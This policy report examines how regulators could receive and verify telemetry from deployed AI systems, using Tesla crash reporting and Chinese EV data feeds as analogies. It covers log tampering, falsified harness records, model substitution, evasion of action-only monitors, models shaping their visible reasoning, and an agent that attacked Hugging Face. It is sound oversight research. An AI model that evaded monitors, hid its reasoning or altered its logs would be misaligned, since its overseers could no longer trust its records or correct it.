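Tesla had data on some crashes that it did not send to NHTSA on time. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into numerous crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025). Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had submitted many of them in a single batch. It blamed the delay on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

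NHTSA's questions suggest several possible causes. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent in September, lists 123 reports that may have been late. In it, NHTSA asks about database outages, faulty communication modules in the cars, and crashes that customers had described to Tesla but that Tesla might never have reported. The revised October letter, also titled *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), adds that Tesla had found some of its datasets were not feeding into its reports at all and had begun working through the backlog.

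It also asks Tesla why it had not reported a crash described in a newspaper. NHTSA could ask because it had an outside source to compare with Tesla's filings. The agency told commenters in 2026 that it also checks police reports and consumer complaints for unreported crashes.

The inquiry raises the question of when a company "knows" what is in its own data. NHTSA's definition of notice covers information in any form, including electronic reports from vehicles, so an unread message on a server arguably starts the reporting period. Yet for some of the crashes, NHTSA asked for the date an employee first learned of them. AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale because their logs contain many conversations that no employee has read, and California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers an incident.

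Late reports can delay repairs. A fatal crash involving Full Self-Driving happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The timing strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the report prompted the update. Tesla's own analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified.

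Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting. A regulator with a direct connection to Tesla's crash database would have had the same gaps in its data, though it might have noticed sooner that some expected data had stopped arriving.

### China's live feed

China collects data from electric vehicles whether or not they crash. Under a national standard from 2016, a device in the vehicle sends readings to the manufacturer at least every 30 seconds, and the manufacturer forwards them to a national platform. The readings include speed, location, total distance driven, battery charge and temperature, and fault warnings. For the most serious type of warning, the device must also send second-by-second readings from the 30 seconds before and after it.

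This is a push system, so the manufacturer could in principle drop or change a reading before the government sees it. But the government would see if a car suddenly stopped transmitting, which it would not learn from an American crash report. The feed also includes the distance each vehicle has travelled. China has used mileage data to check that subsidised commercial vehicles were being driven.

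The 2016 standard was written mainly with batteries in mind, and its list of readings did not include whether driver assistance was switched on. The readings updated every few seconds and could show an official that a car had braked sharply from 100 kilometres an hour, but not whether a person or software had been driving. NHTSA's crash reports contain much less data, but they do record whether the software was on.

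### Crashes per mile

A count of crashes means little without the distance driven. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles, and another reports 10 crashes in 2 million. The first has four times as many crashes but a lower crash rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 5.

NHTSA's standing order does not require companies to report mileage. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency to make companies report mileage, the number of vehicles in use, the types of road and the methods behind their public safety claims. The senators argued that without this information, NHTSA could not tell whether those claims were true.

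The letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, gives examples of how Tesla's published figures could mislead. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed. If human drivers had ten towed crashes over some distance, and an airbag went off in five of them, an equally safe Tesla would have five airbag crashes over the same distance and appear twice as safe. Tesla also counted a crash only if Full Self-Driving had been on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet.

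NHTSA had already rejected similar proposals in May. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way of ranking companies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. This defence is partly reasonable, because a single crash report can expose a dangerous fault. But an official who sees a company's reports double in a year also needs to know whether its cars drove twice as far. Reporting mileage would probably be a small extra burden for Tesla, which already uses telemetry to total its fleet's mileage.

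Adjusting for mileage alone would not make the comparison fair, because a driver-assistance system might do most of its driving on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, while the driver takes over on difficult streets. AI companies would similarly need to report how many answers their systems gave and what kinds of questions they answered. A chatbot that gives 10,000 harmful answers in 100 million has a lower rate of harm than one that gives 5,000 in 10 million, but it may not be safer if it mostly answers low-risk questions, such as those about cooking.

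The public sees even less than NHTSA does. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold their description of a crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly does this. Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in the federal data and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, November 2026).

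### Harm without a crash

A crash is easy to define, since NHTSA's definition requires a physical impact and actual or alleged damage or injury, and the company does not have to decide who was at fault. Working out the cause is harder, even with good records. NHTSA could not determine what happened in 131 of its 956 Autopilot cases, about one in seven. In another 81, the crash was unrelated to Autopilot or the system was not fully on.

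Dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash is much harder to count. NHTSA has been investigating Teslas that ran red lights or crossed into oncoming traffic while using Full Self-Driving. By December 2025 it had documented 80 violations, of which 62 came from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla and 4 from the media (Electrek, 2026). Tesla supplied far fewer cases than drivers did, even though its cars carry cameras and it collects enormous amounts of data.

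NHTSA then asked Tesla to find more traffic violations. Running a red light does not set off an airbag, so Tesla searched its records for words that people might use to describe a violation. Most of the results were irrelevant. In January 2026, Tesla told the agency that it still had 8,313 records to read, at about 300 a day, and asked for five more weeks (NHTSA, 2026). In February, it asked for more time to convert vehicle data and video into files that NHTSA could open (NHTSA, 2026).

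Driverless cars can also cause harm by standing still. In July 2026, NHTSA's head said they showed a "clear pattern" of interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A car that blocks an ambulance for five minutes may contribute to a death without hitting anyone, and the crash reporting order does not cover such cases. The senators wanted companies to report them, along with traffic violations and sudden stops. In May, NHTSA had declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden. The government is working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

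Most chatbot harms are more like an automated vehicle blocking an ambulance than a crash, because nothing in the system automatically detects them. The company has to search its logs for signs of harm, as Tesla searched for red lights. AI agents are sometimes easier to monitor, because software can record that an agent contacted a forbidden server or deleted a file. When that happens, a company could save a record of everything the agent did in the preceding minutes. But a regulator that received only those records would miss damage an agent caused with permitted commands, just as Tesla could miss a crash that didn't set off an airbag.

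## What would a telemetry feed from a deployed AI system contain?

China's feed from electric vehicles cannot show whether a person or software was driving, because its designers were mainly thinking about batteries. An authority could make a similar mistake with AI if it started with the data companies have. It would do better to start with a question it needs to answer, then work out which records would answer it.

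The table does this for three questions. No law sets these requirements, and the periods are rough judgements.

| Question | Fields | Level of detail | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approved version running? | Identifiers for the model, its instructions, filters and tools; number of answers from each combination | One record per change; hourly totals | About an hour | Several years |
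| How often do harmful outputs occur? | Number of answers; classifier's scores, version and threshold; reviewers' decisions | Totals for all traffic; text for a sample | A day to a week | Totals for years; text for about six months |
| What did an agent do before an incident? | Identifiers for the agent, customer and task; each command and its result; permissions; human approvals | Every step | Company records at once; authority reads after an incident | At least six months; longer after an incident |

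A feed that met the strictest requirement in every column would send the authority every conversation within the hour and keep it for years. Separating the questions avoids this, because the first can be answered without any conversations and the third requires a lot of detail about very few.

There is no settled standard for monitoring deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One workshop participant said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. The report also lists how often to monitor as an open question.

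### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but not a telemetry feed. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The EU postponed this duty, among others, until at least December 2027.

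Article 12 sets out what the logs are for but lets the provider choose the fields, except for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a crowd for faces on a watch list. Logs for these systems must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. An investigator could use these to examine a false match but not a missed match, because the required minimum does not include inputs that matched nobody.

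Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26. Six months could be too short for a hiring tool. If the tool rejects someone in January and they first suspect discrimination in September, the logs may be gone unless the provider decided that the tool's purpose required keeping them longer.

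An engineering guide to Article 12, *Record-Keeping*, suggests that a log of each *inference* (one run of the model) can serve all three of the article's purposes. Engineers can use the log to find inputs that cause bad behaviour, detect gradual changes in the data and check that the system is working. The guide also recommends recording which data and process produced the model, so engineers can trace a fault back to the model's training.

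Companies can fall short in several ways even if they log something. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, sort the failures into five types:

- The log leaves out whole kinds of event.
- Its records lack necessary fields.
- The company deletes it too soon.
- The company records events by hand, or only a sample of them.
- Nobody can tell which version of the system produced a record.

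Driouich and colleagues treat six fields as mandatory: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. This list is a sensible starting point for a feed, but it is more specific than Article 12, so a provider might argue that the law doesn't require all six. Article 12's duties also don't cover an ordinary chatbot.

### What monitoring software already records

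Many companies already collect telemetry to fix faults and control costs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common field names so that different programs can read the data. For each call to a model, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include the model's name, the length of the input and output, any error, and an identifier for the conversation where one is available.

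By default, the software should not record the conversation itself. OpenTelemetry warns that the text is often sensitive and large, and recommends that companies concerned about either store it separately and put only a reference to it in the telemetry. This design would also suit a regulator, which could receive the small records continuously and request the text of particular conversations when it had a reason and a legal power to do so.

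The conventions are not yet stable enough to copy into a law. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. Existing software is also supposed to keep its older version of the field names unless the user switches, so two companies could both follow OpenTelemetry but send a regulator differently named fields. The regulator would have to specify a version and update it regularly, as the Dutch gambling authority does with its data model.

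Installing logging software can be fairly quick. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, followed an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles. Its products were not high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare for the AI Act. Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records a model's inputs and outputs, in about 32 working hours over two days. They hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer's deadline was close.

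The startup's engineers soon found the logs useful because they could trace the errors customers reported instead of relying on incomplete descriptions. In a workshop, eight staff members rated logging as valuable but saw technical documentation as mostly a burden. This suggests a feed is more likely to stay accurate if its records also help engineers do their own work.

This evidence comes from only one company, however, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer. The 32 hours covered recording the data, but not converting them to an authority's format or keeping a connection working. The logs identified the customer organisation using the system but not the individual. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos count this as a gap under Article 12, although the rule about identifying people applies only to remote biometric systems. The omission would matter more in a feed meant to show who had approved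 an agent's action.

### Is the approved version running?

Authorities rarely approve an AI system in advance, so the "approved" version is usually the one the company assessed and described in its filings. That version includes more than the model. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model's weights, by editing the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. The feed should therefore identify the instructions, filters and tools in use as well as the model.

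OpenTelemetry's fields provide part of this. They record both the model the application requested and the one that responded, which can differ. For example, a request for "gpt-4" might get an answer from "gpt-4-0613". The field for the provider's name is less reliable because many companies offer models through the same interface as OpenAI, so the software records its best guess.

A company could also retrain a model and keep the old name, in which case the name field would not change. The feed could instead carry two fingerprints like those in the French gambling safe, one for the weights and one for the instructions. The authority would then see that the instructions had changed without having to read them. But correcting a comma changes a fingerprint just as much as deleting a safety rule does, so each change record should include a short description of the change and whether the company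 considers it material.

The feed also needs to count answers by version. Suppose the company from the earlier example, whose chatbot gives about 1.1 million answers a day, tests a new version on 5% of its traffic. A record that the approved version is running would be accurate but would omit the about 55,000 answers a day that come from the new one. Hourly totals would be frequent enough, since a regulator is unlikely to act within minutes. The company should keep the records for years, because a complaint or lawsuit may concern a version that it withdrew long ago.

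### How often do harmful outputs occur?

An authority needs the total number of answers to calculate a rate of harm, just as it needs mileage to calculate a crash rate. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* suggests that governments ask the companies hosting models for the total volume of use, broken down by sector and region. It also suggests asking how many requests a system declined and how many accounts the company closed. It warns that reporting these figures could encourage companies to detect less misuse.

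For each answer the company checks, OpenTelemetry has fields for the name of the test, the score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. The authority would also need the classifier's version and threshold to tell a change in the chatbot from a change in the measurement. Officials would still have to read some conversations to check whether the labels were right, and serious violations can be so rare that this takes a very large sample.

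Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 breaks a rule against helping people build weapons. The chance that *n* random conversations all comply is 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. An authority would therefore need about 300,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one violation. On average, a sample of that size would contain three violations.

Officials can't read 300,000 conversations, so they would probably use a classifier to narrow them down. If it flags 1% of innocent conversations, it will flag about 3,000 of them alongside the expected three violations, so roughly 999 out of every 1,000 flagged conversations would contain no violation. Reading them all would take about 100 hours at two minutes each.

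Three violations would also be too few to show a trend. If an authority found three in one month and six in the next, it could not conclude that the problem had doubled, because nine violations split at random between two equal samples would divide at least that unevenly about half the time. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the authority would need around 100 violations, and so about 10 million conversations. The classifier would produce 100,000 false alarms in a sample that size.

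Finding no violations in a sample is only mildly reassuring. If a sample of 300,000 conversations contains none, the true rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, but a service with 100 million conversations a quarter could still have nearly 1,000 violations in that time.

A second, slower classifier could remove most of the false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 100,000 innocent conversations that the first had flagged, only 1,000 would remain, and officials could read them all. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because both classifiers could make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging crime novels.

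Violations that the classifier misses are much harder to count. Suppose it misses 20 of the 100 violations in the sample of 10 million. Those 20 would be among about 9.9 million unflagged conversations, or one in 495,000. Officials would have to read about 1.5 million of these at random for a 95% chance of finding even one. They could estimate the miss rate with far less work by using the secret, pre-judged answers discussed earlier, though real users may break the rules in ways that such a test doesn't include.

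All these calculations assume a random sample of all traffic, which a company's stored telemetry may not be. Engineers often save every error, so they can fix it, but only a small share of ordinary requests. An authority that calculated a rate from this data would get the wrong answer unless the feed included the share saved from each group. Conversations that users volunteer aren't random either, since people planning crimes are unlikely to volunteer theirs.

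### What did the agent do before the incident?

An investigator needs to see an agent's steps in order, including what the user asked for, which tools the agent used, what it sent to each tool, what each tool returned, and whether a person approved. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for the agent's identifier and version, and the conventions for model calls also cover tools. In one of their examples, a model calls a weather tool for Paris, and the tool returns rainy weather and a temperature of 57°F.

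The default settings would leave out most of this. The software normally records the tool's name, but the company has to opt in to record the instructions the tool received and the result. If an agent deleted a customer's files, a default log might show that it used a file tool at 14:02 without an error, but not which files it deleted. Applications also often run tools with their own code, so their developers may have to add logging to that code.

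Rerunning the agent would not reliably fill the gap, because an agent can act differently when given the same task twice. OpenTelemetry has a field for the *seed*, a number that helps make a model's random choices repeatable. Reusing the seed only makes the same result more likely, so the company still has to record what the agent did.

The record also has to go back far enough to cover the whole incident. A window of 30 seconds on either side of an incident, like the one for Chinese electric vehicles, might be enough for an agent that suddenly deletes files, but not for the financial assistant that Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagined, which misled clients for weeks. A company could keep the full record for at least six months, stop deleting it when an incident comes to light, and give the authority only the part that concerns the incident.

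Incidents involving several agents are harder to reconstruct. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Each agent could instead number its own steps and note which message prompted each one. An investigator could then work out the order of events even if the computers' clocks were out of sync.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* draws on Alan Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper *Visibility into AI Agents* to recommend that agents carry identifiers, so that outsiders would know they were dealing with an agent and which developer was accountable. OpenAI took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own tests, and an identifier in Hugging Face's logs might have helped it do so sooner. But an agent that has escaped its controls might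 not attach one. Chan and colleagues also warn that users can easily remove watermarks from text.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. A regulator would want this text because it can reveal a plan that the agent's commands don't, but it is becoming a weaker signal. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Yet the institute says other methods can't fully replace visible reasoning. When it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than older ones to evade a monitor that had access only to their actions.

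A feed should therefore include written reasoning where it exists, but an authority should not treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that nothing went wrong. It should also avoid fining companies for the content of that reasoning, because they could respond by training models to write less revealing text. Rao and colleagues quote a prediction that keeping the reasoning useful may require developers to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs, a "monitorability tax".

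Even complete records of an agent's steps can miss mistakes by the people supervising it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible or from weak human oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture. For example, a log might show that a recruiter confirmed a hiring tool's ranking, but not that the recruiter approved 200 rankings in ten minutes without opening a CV. Recording how long each ranking was open and how often the recruiter changed one would help, but it would also mean monitoring the recruiter closely.

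### Who holds the data?

One company rarely has all these records. The table shows what each usually has when different companies fill the four roles.

| Company | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, version history, test results | Use of the model on other companies' servers |
| Cloud host | Volume and timing of use; text passing through its servers | Why people use the model and what happens afterwards |
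| Application maker | Hidden instructions, conversations, tool calls | Details of the model and its training |
| Deployer | Who used the system, the final decision, complaints | Most technical records, if the application runs elsewhere |

Some companies fill several roles. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and makes the application, so a single feed could cover most of ChatGPT's use. By contrast, *The Role of Governments* gives the example of Mistral Large, which Mistral developed and Microsoft hosted for application makers. A feed from Mistral alone would miss what happened on Microsoft's servers. The host receives the text, but its customers often expect it not to read it.

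A single question about hiring software, for example, can require records from several companies. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank to study a system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that builds the hiring system is responsible for its compliance, but it may not get the technical information it needs from the model's provider.

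Suppose an authority wants to know whether the system started giving older applicants lower scores in March. The software company has the scores, the employer knows who got an interview, and the model's provider knows whether it updated the model that month. To match these records, the authority needs an identifier that appears in all three sets. OpenTelemetry includes identifiers for each response and each conversation, but the feed's rules would have to require every company to keep them.

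Deployers' records can also have gaps. Rao and colleagues note that employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts even when their employer provides an authorised tool. The employer's logs would not include this use, and in the provider's logs it would look like private use.

### Open-weight models and unstored conversations

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. A cloud company that hosts the model can still count requests, and an application maker that runs it on rented servers has the records. But if thousands of people run it on their own computers, no central company receives telemetry, and collecting it at scale would be very difficult.

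Users can also retrain an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A feed from the original developer would show none of this, so a law that relied on it could make the developer look unusually safe. An authority could still require logs from a bank or employer that used such a model in a high-risk system, because the AI Act's logging duties apply to the system whichever model it uses. For private use, the authority would have to rely mostly on complaints, police investigations and harmful content that appears online.

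Business customers whose contracts forbid storage create a different gap. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that privacy commitments to such customers may stop a provider from sharing information about them. In the chatbot example, these customers account for a tenth of the traffic, or 10 million answers a quarter, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the contracts allowed it, the company could run its classifier on each answer, then delete the text and keep only the score, the time and the version.

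This would give the authority a complete count of answers, but only a rough idea of how many were harmful. A classifier that caught four harmful answers in five and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 800 harmful answers and about 100,000 innocent ones. Reviewers could not tell them apart because the text would be gone. The authority could assume that flagged answers were harmful as often as in the stored traffic, but a law firm's staff probably ask different questions from the general public. To get a better estimate, the authority would have to ask the customers for any copies they had kept.

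## How could a regulator know that the feed is genuine and complete?

A regulator that received all these records would still need to know that nobody had altered them, that none were missing, that they came from the model the public uses, and that the company had calculated any totals correctly. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) says that automated compliance checks need information that outsiders can verify, sometimes without seeing the underlying data, and that researchers still consider this an open problem. Some parts of the problem are much closer to being solved than others.

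| Question | Main techniques | How far they have got |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the records? | Signatures and hash chains | Cheap enough for any deployment |
| Are any records missing? | Sequence numbers, independent records, test queries | Simple in principle; small trials with AI agents |
| Do they come from the model people use? | Attestation, statistical comparison of answers | Secure hardware runs large models; most comparisons need the model's weights |
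| Are the totals right? | Secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs | Prototypes, one of them with a 400-billion-parameter model |

### Has anyone altered the records?

In a *hash chain*, each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, as in the French gambling safe. Suppose an accountancy firm's AI agent produces three records. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

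| Number | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened a client's folder | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Deleted 40 files | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Emailed the client a summary | 7c20 | e94b |

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents may do. The system calculates each fingerprint from the record's number, its contents and the previous fingerprint. If an employee changes "40" to "4" in record 2, its fingerprint might become 51d8, which doesn't match the stored 7c20. If the employee replaces the stored fingerprint too, it won't match the 7c20 that record 3 still contains.

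But the employee could also recalculate record 3, and the chain would then pass every check. Deleting record 3 instead would leave a valid chain of two records. The regulator can detect either change only if someone outside the company already has a copy of the last fingerprint, e94b. If an AI company sent its latest fingerprint to the regulator every minute, it could secretly rewrite only the records from the last minute. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about users' conversations.

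*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a digital signature to each record as the software creates it. This stops a hacker without the signing key from forging records, and makes it harder for the company to deny later that a record is its own. The company has the key, though, so it can still sign a false record.

Hash chains need little computing or storage. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for 3 billion chatbot answers a day would take up 96 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. A company can also delete personal data without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* calculates its fingerprints from short digests of sensitive text, so a company can erase the text when the retention period ends and still show that the chain is intact.

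### Are any records missing?

A log can be incomplete even when its hash chain is intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues altered a *harness*, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and writes the log. They made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

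SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, also had real omissions in its records. If the model asked for several actions at once, SWE-agent refused and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs in one set, and the saved records contained no sign that anything was missing.

Sequence numbers reveal such gaps only if the software assigns them early enough. If the accountancy firm's agent had emailed a stranger between records 2 and 3 and the harness had not logged it, the numbers would still run 1, 2, 3. If a separate gateway numbered every request before the agent could act on it, the missing email would leave a gap in the numbers, unless the email had bypassed the gateway.

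The regulator therefore needs a second record, preferably one that the agent's operator doesn't write. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a case in which an agent's signed, chained log lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. The auditor knows that something is wrong but can't yet tell what. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its normal path, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the account.

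Zhao also proves that a company's own log cannot establish that every action followed the rules if the company could have left out a violation without changing any independent record. The log would look the same whether or not the violation happened. One verified violation, however, is enough to disprove the company's claim that it always complied.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record by keeping a ledger, outside the harness, of the harness's messages to and from the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. Comparing the ledger with the harness's own log exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, without wrongly flagging any of 84 unaltered logs. In a separate test, people who read altered logs without a ledger spotted only 37% of them. This is strong evidence for keeping a second record, though the tasks lasted at most seven minutes. None of the 16 agent frameworks they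 examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Whoever runs the ledger could falsify it too. In this experiment, the model's provider had its own copies of all 708 model calls, and they matched the ledger exactly. But a developer that runs agents on its own model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, is also the provider, so an independent copy would have to come from a cloud host, a customer or a website that the agent visited.

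Billing records can serve the same purpose for a chatbot, because customers have a reason to check their invoices. The company in the earlier example doesn't log conversations with some business customers. If it bills those customers for 10 million answers in a quarter, the regulator knows that 10 million answers are missing from the log. Free users get no invoices, so the regulator would have to compare the number of logged answers with the computing time the servers used. That comparison is rough because long answers take more computing than short ones, so it might reveal that a whole product is missing from the log, but not that 1,000 answers are.

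The regulator can also send test queries from ordinary accounts, save the answers, and later check that they appear in the log. If the company omits conversations at random, the regulator needs about 30 queries for a 95% chance of catching at least one omission when 10% of conversations are missing, 300 when 1% are missing, and 3,000 when 0.1% are missing.

However, real omissions are rarely random. Test queries from personal accounts would never reveal that business traffic was missing, so the regulator needs to send queries from every type of account, in several languages and on every app. Even then, thousands of ordinary queries could miss a fault that affects only conversations in which the safety filter crashes.

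### Is it the model that people use?

Companies sometimes sell access to one model under another's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 unofficial resellers. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers tested. A large developer has more reputation to lose than a reseller, but it could still save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model at busy times.

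A regulator can look for this by analysing the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and these tend to make all the answers more surprising or all of them less so. The method adjusts for this shift, then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

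An audit of 200 answers cost less than $0.16 in API charges. When the researchers replaced 10% of answers with another model's, the test detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It almost never detected the switch in one combination, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. The test wrongly flagged honest providers no more than 6.9% of the time.

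Compressed copies of a model are also hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the original models' answers from those of versions with less precise weights. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A provider could also recognise test questions and use the advertised model only for those.

*API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI don't publish. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) instead asks a trusted copy of the model many questions and records how often it gives each one-token answer (a token is a word or part of one). The method then compares these frequencies with those of the public service. A regulator could collect the reference answers during an official evaluation and test the public version later from ordinary accounts, but it would need new reference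 answers whenever the company made a legitimate update.

Attestation lets a regulator check which software a machine is running, rather than checking the machine's answers. Some chips can run software in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. When the software starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key linked to the manufacturer. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the company registered. The fingerprint has to cover the model's weights, filters and hidden instructions as well as the program that loads them.

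This is now practical for some large models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1.5% for a model with 229 billion weights on four chips, and about 3% on eight. Standard software could be 30–40% slower until they changed its configuration. They work for a company in this business, but Cai and colleagues had earlier measured a similar slowdown, under 3%, for a much smaller model under heavy load. Asad and Grunseid used only one server, so their results may not apply to models spread across several.

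They also didn't test whether an attacker could break the protection. Attestation depends on the chip manufacturer's keys and design, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that this form of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

A company could also show the regulator one attested server while its other servers ran something else. To prevent this, each answer could carry a signed statement linking it to the model that produced it. The regulator could then check these statements on the public service, using test accounts that it hasn't identified to the company.

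### Are the totals right?

If a regulator has all the individual records, it can add them up itself. It needs other methods when privacy or trade secrets prevent it from seeing them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use secure hardware to test a model without revealing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the company:

1. The auditor and regulator agree on the test program and questions.
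2. A secure machine starts up and proves which software it is running.
3. The company sends it an encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
4. The machine decrypts both, runs the test and outputs only the overall score.
5. It publishes a signed statement linking that score to fingerprints of the model, program and questions.

Their prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with $0.12 and 202 tokens a second on a graphics chip without the protection. Most of the difference came from not using a graphics chip. Newer measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest that the same design could run much faster today, though they didn't test the audit procedure.

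A regulator could use the same approach to count harmful answers, by sending its own classifier to a secure machine that would read the company's 90 million logged conversations and output only the total. The Bank of England doubted in 2020 that it would ever run its own code on banks' systems. Companies might object less if the code could output only a total they had agreed to share.

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a regulator can rely on mathematics instead of trusting the chip. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then produces a proof that a particular answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model again.

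Such proofs used to be far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works with a model about 30 times that size. In the same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system that proves longer answers from smaller models.

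| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token | 32 billion parameters |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | A whole answer, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens |
| Computing time | About 70–95 times normal processing of the text | 41–50 times normal processing |
| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No |

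The figures for computing time aren't directly comparable, because the two systems use different models and baselines. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the 70–95 range, and Song gives a similar one. Solberg estimates that a proof for a text of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. But anyone who collected about 20,000 of Sable's proofs could work out the model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

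Proving every answer this way would take too much computing for any laboratory, but a laboratory could prove a random sample. Suppose it gives 3 billion answers a day and must prove 1,000 of them, which the regulator chooses only after receiving the day's last log fingerprint. If each proof took 90 times as much computing as the answer, the sample would add about 0.003% to the laboratory's computing. If 0.3% of all the answers came from the wrong model, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

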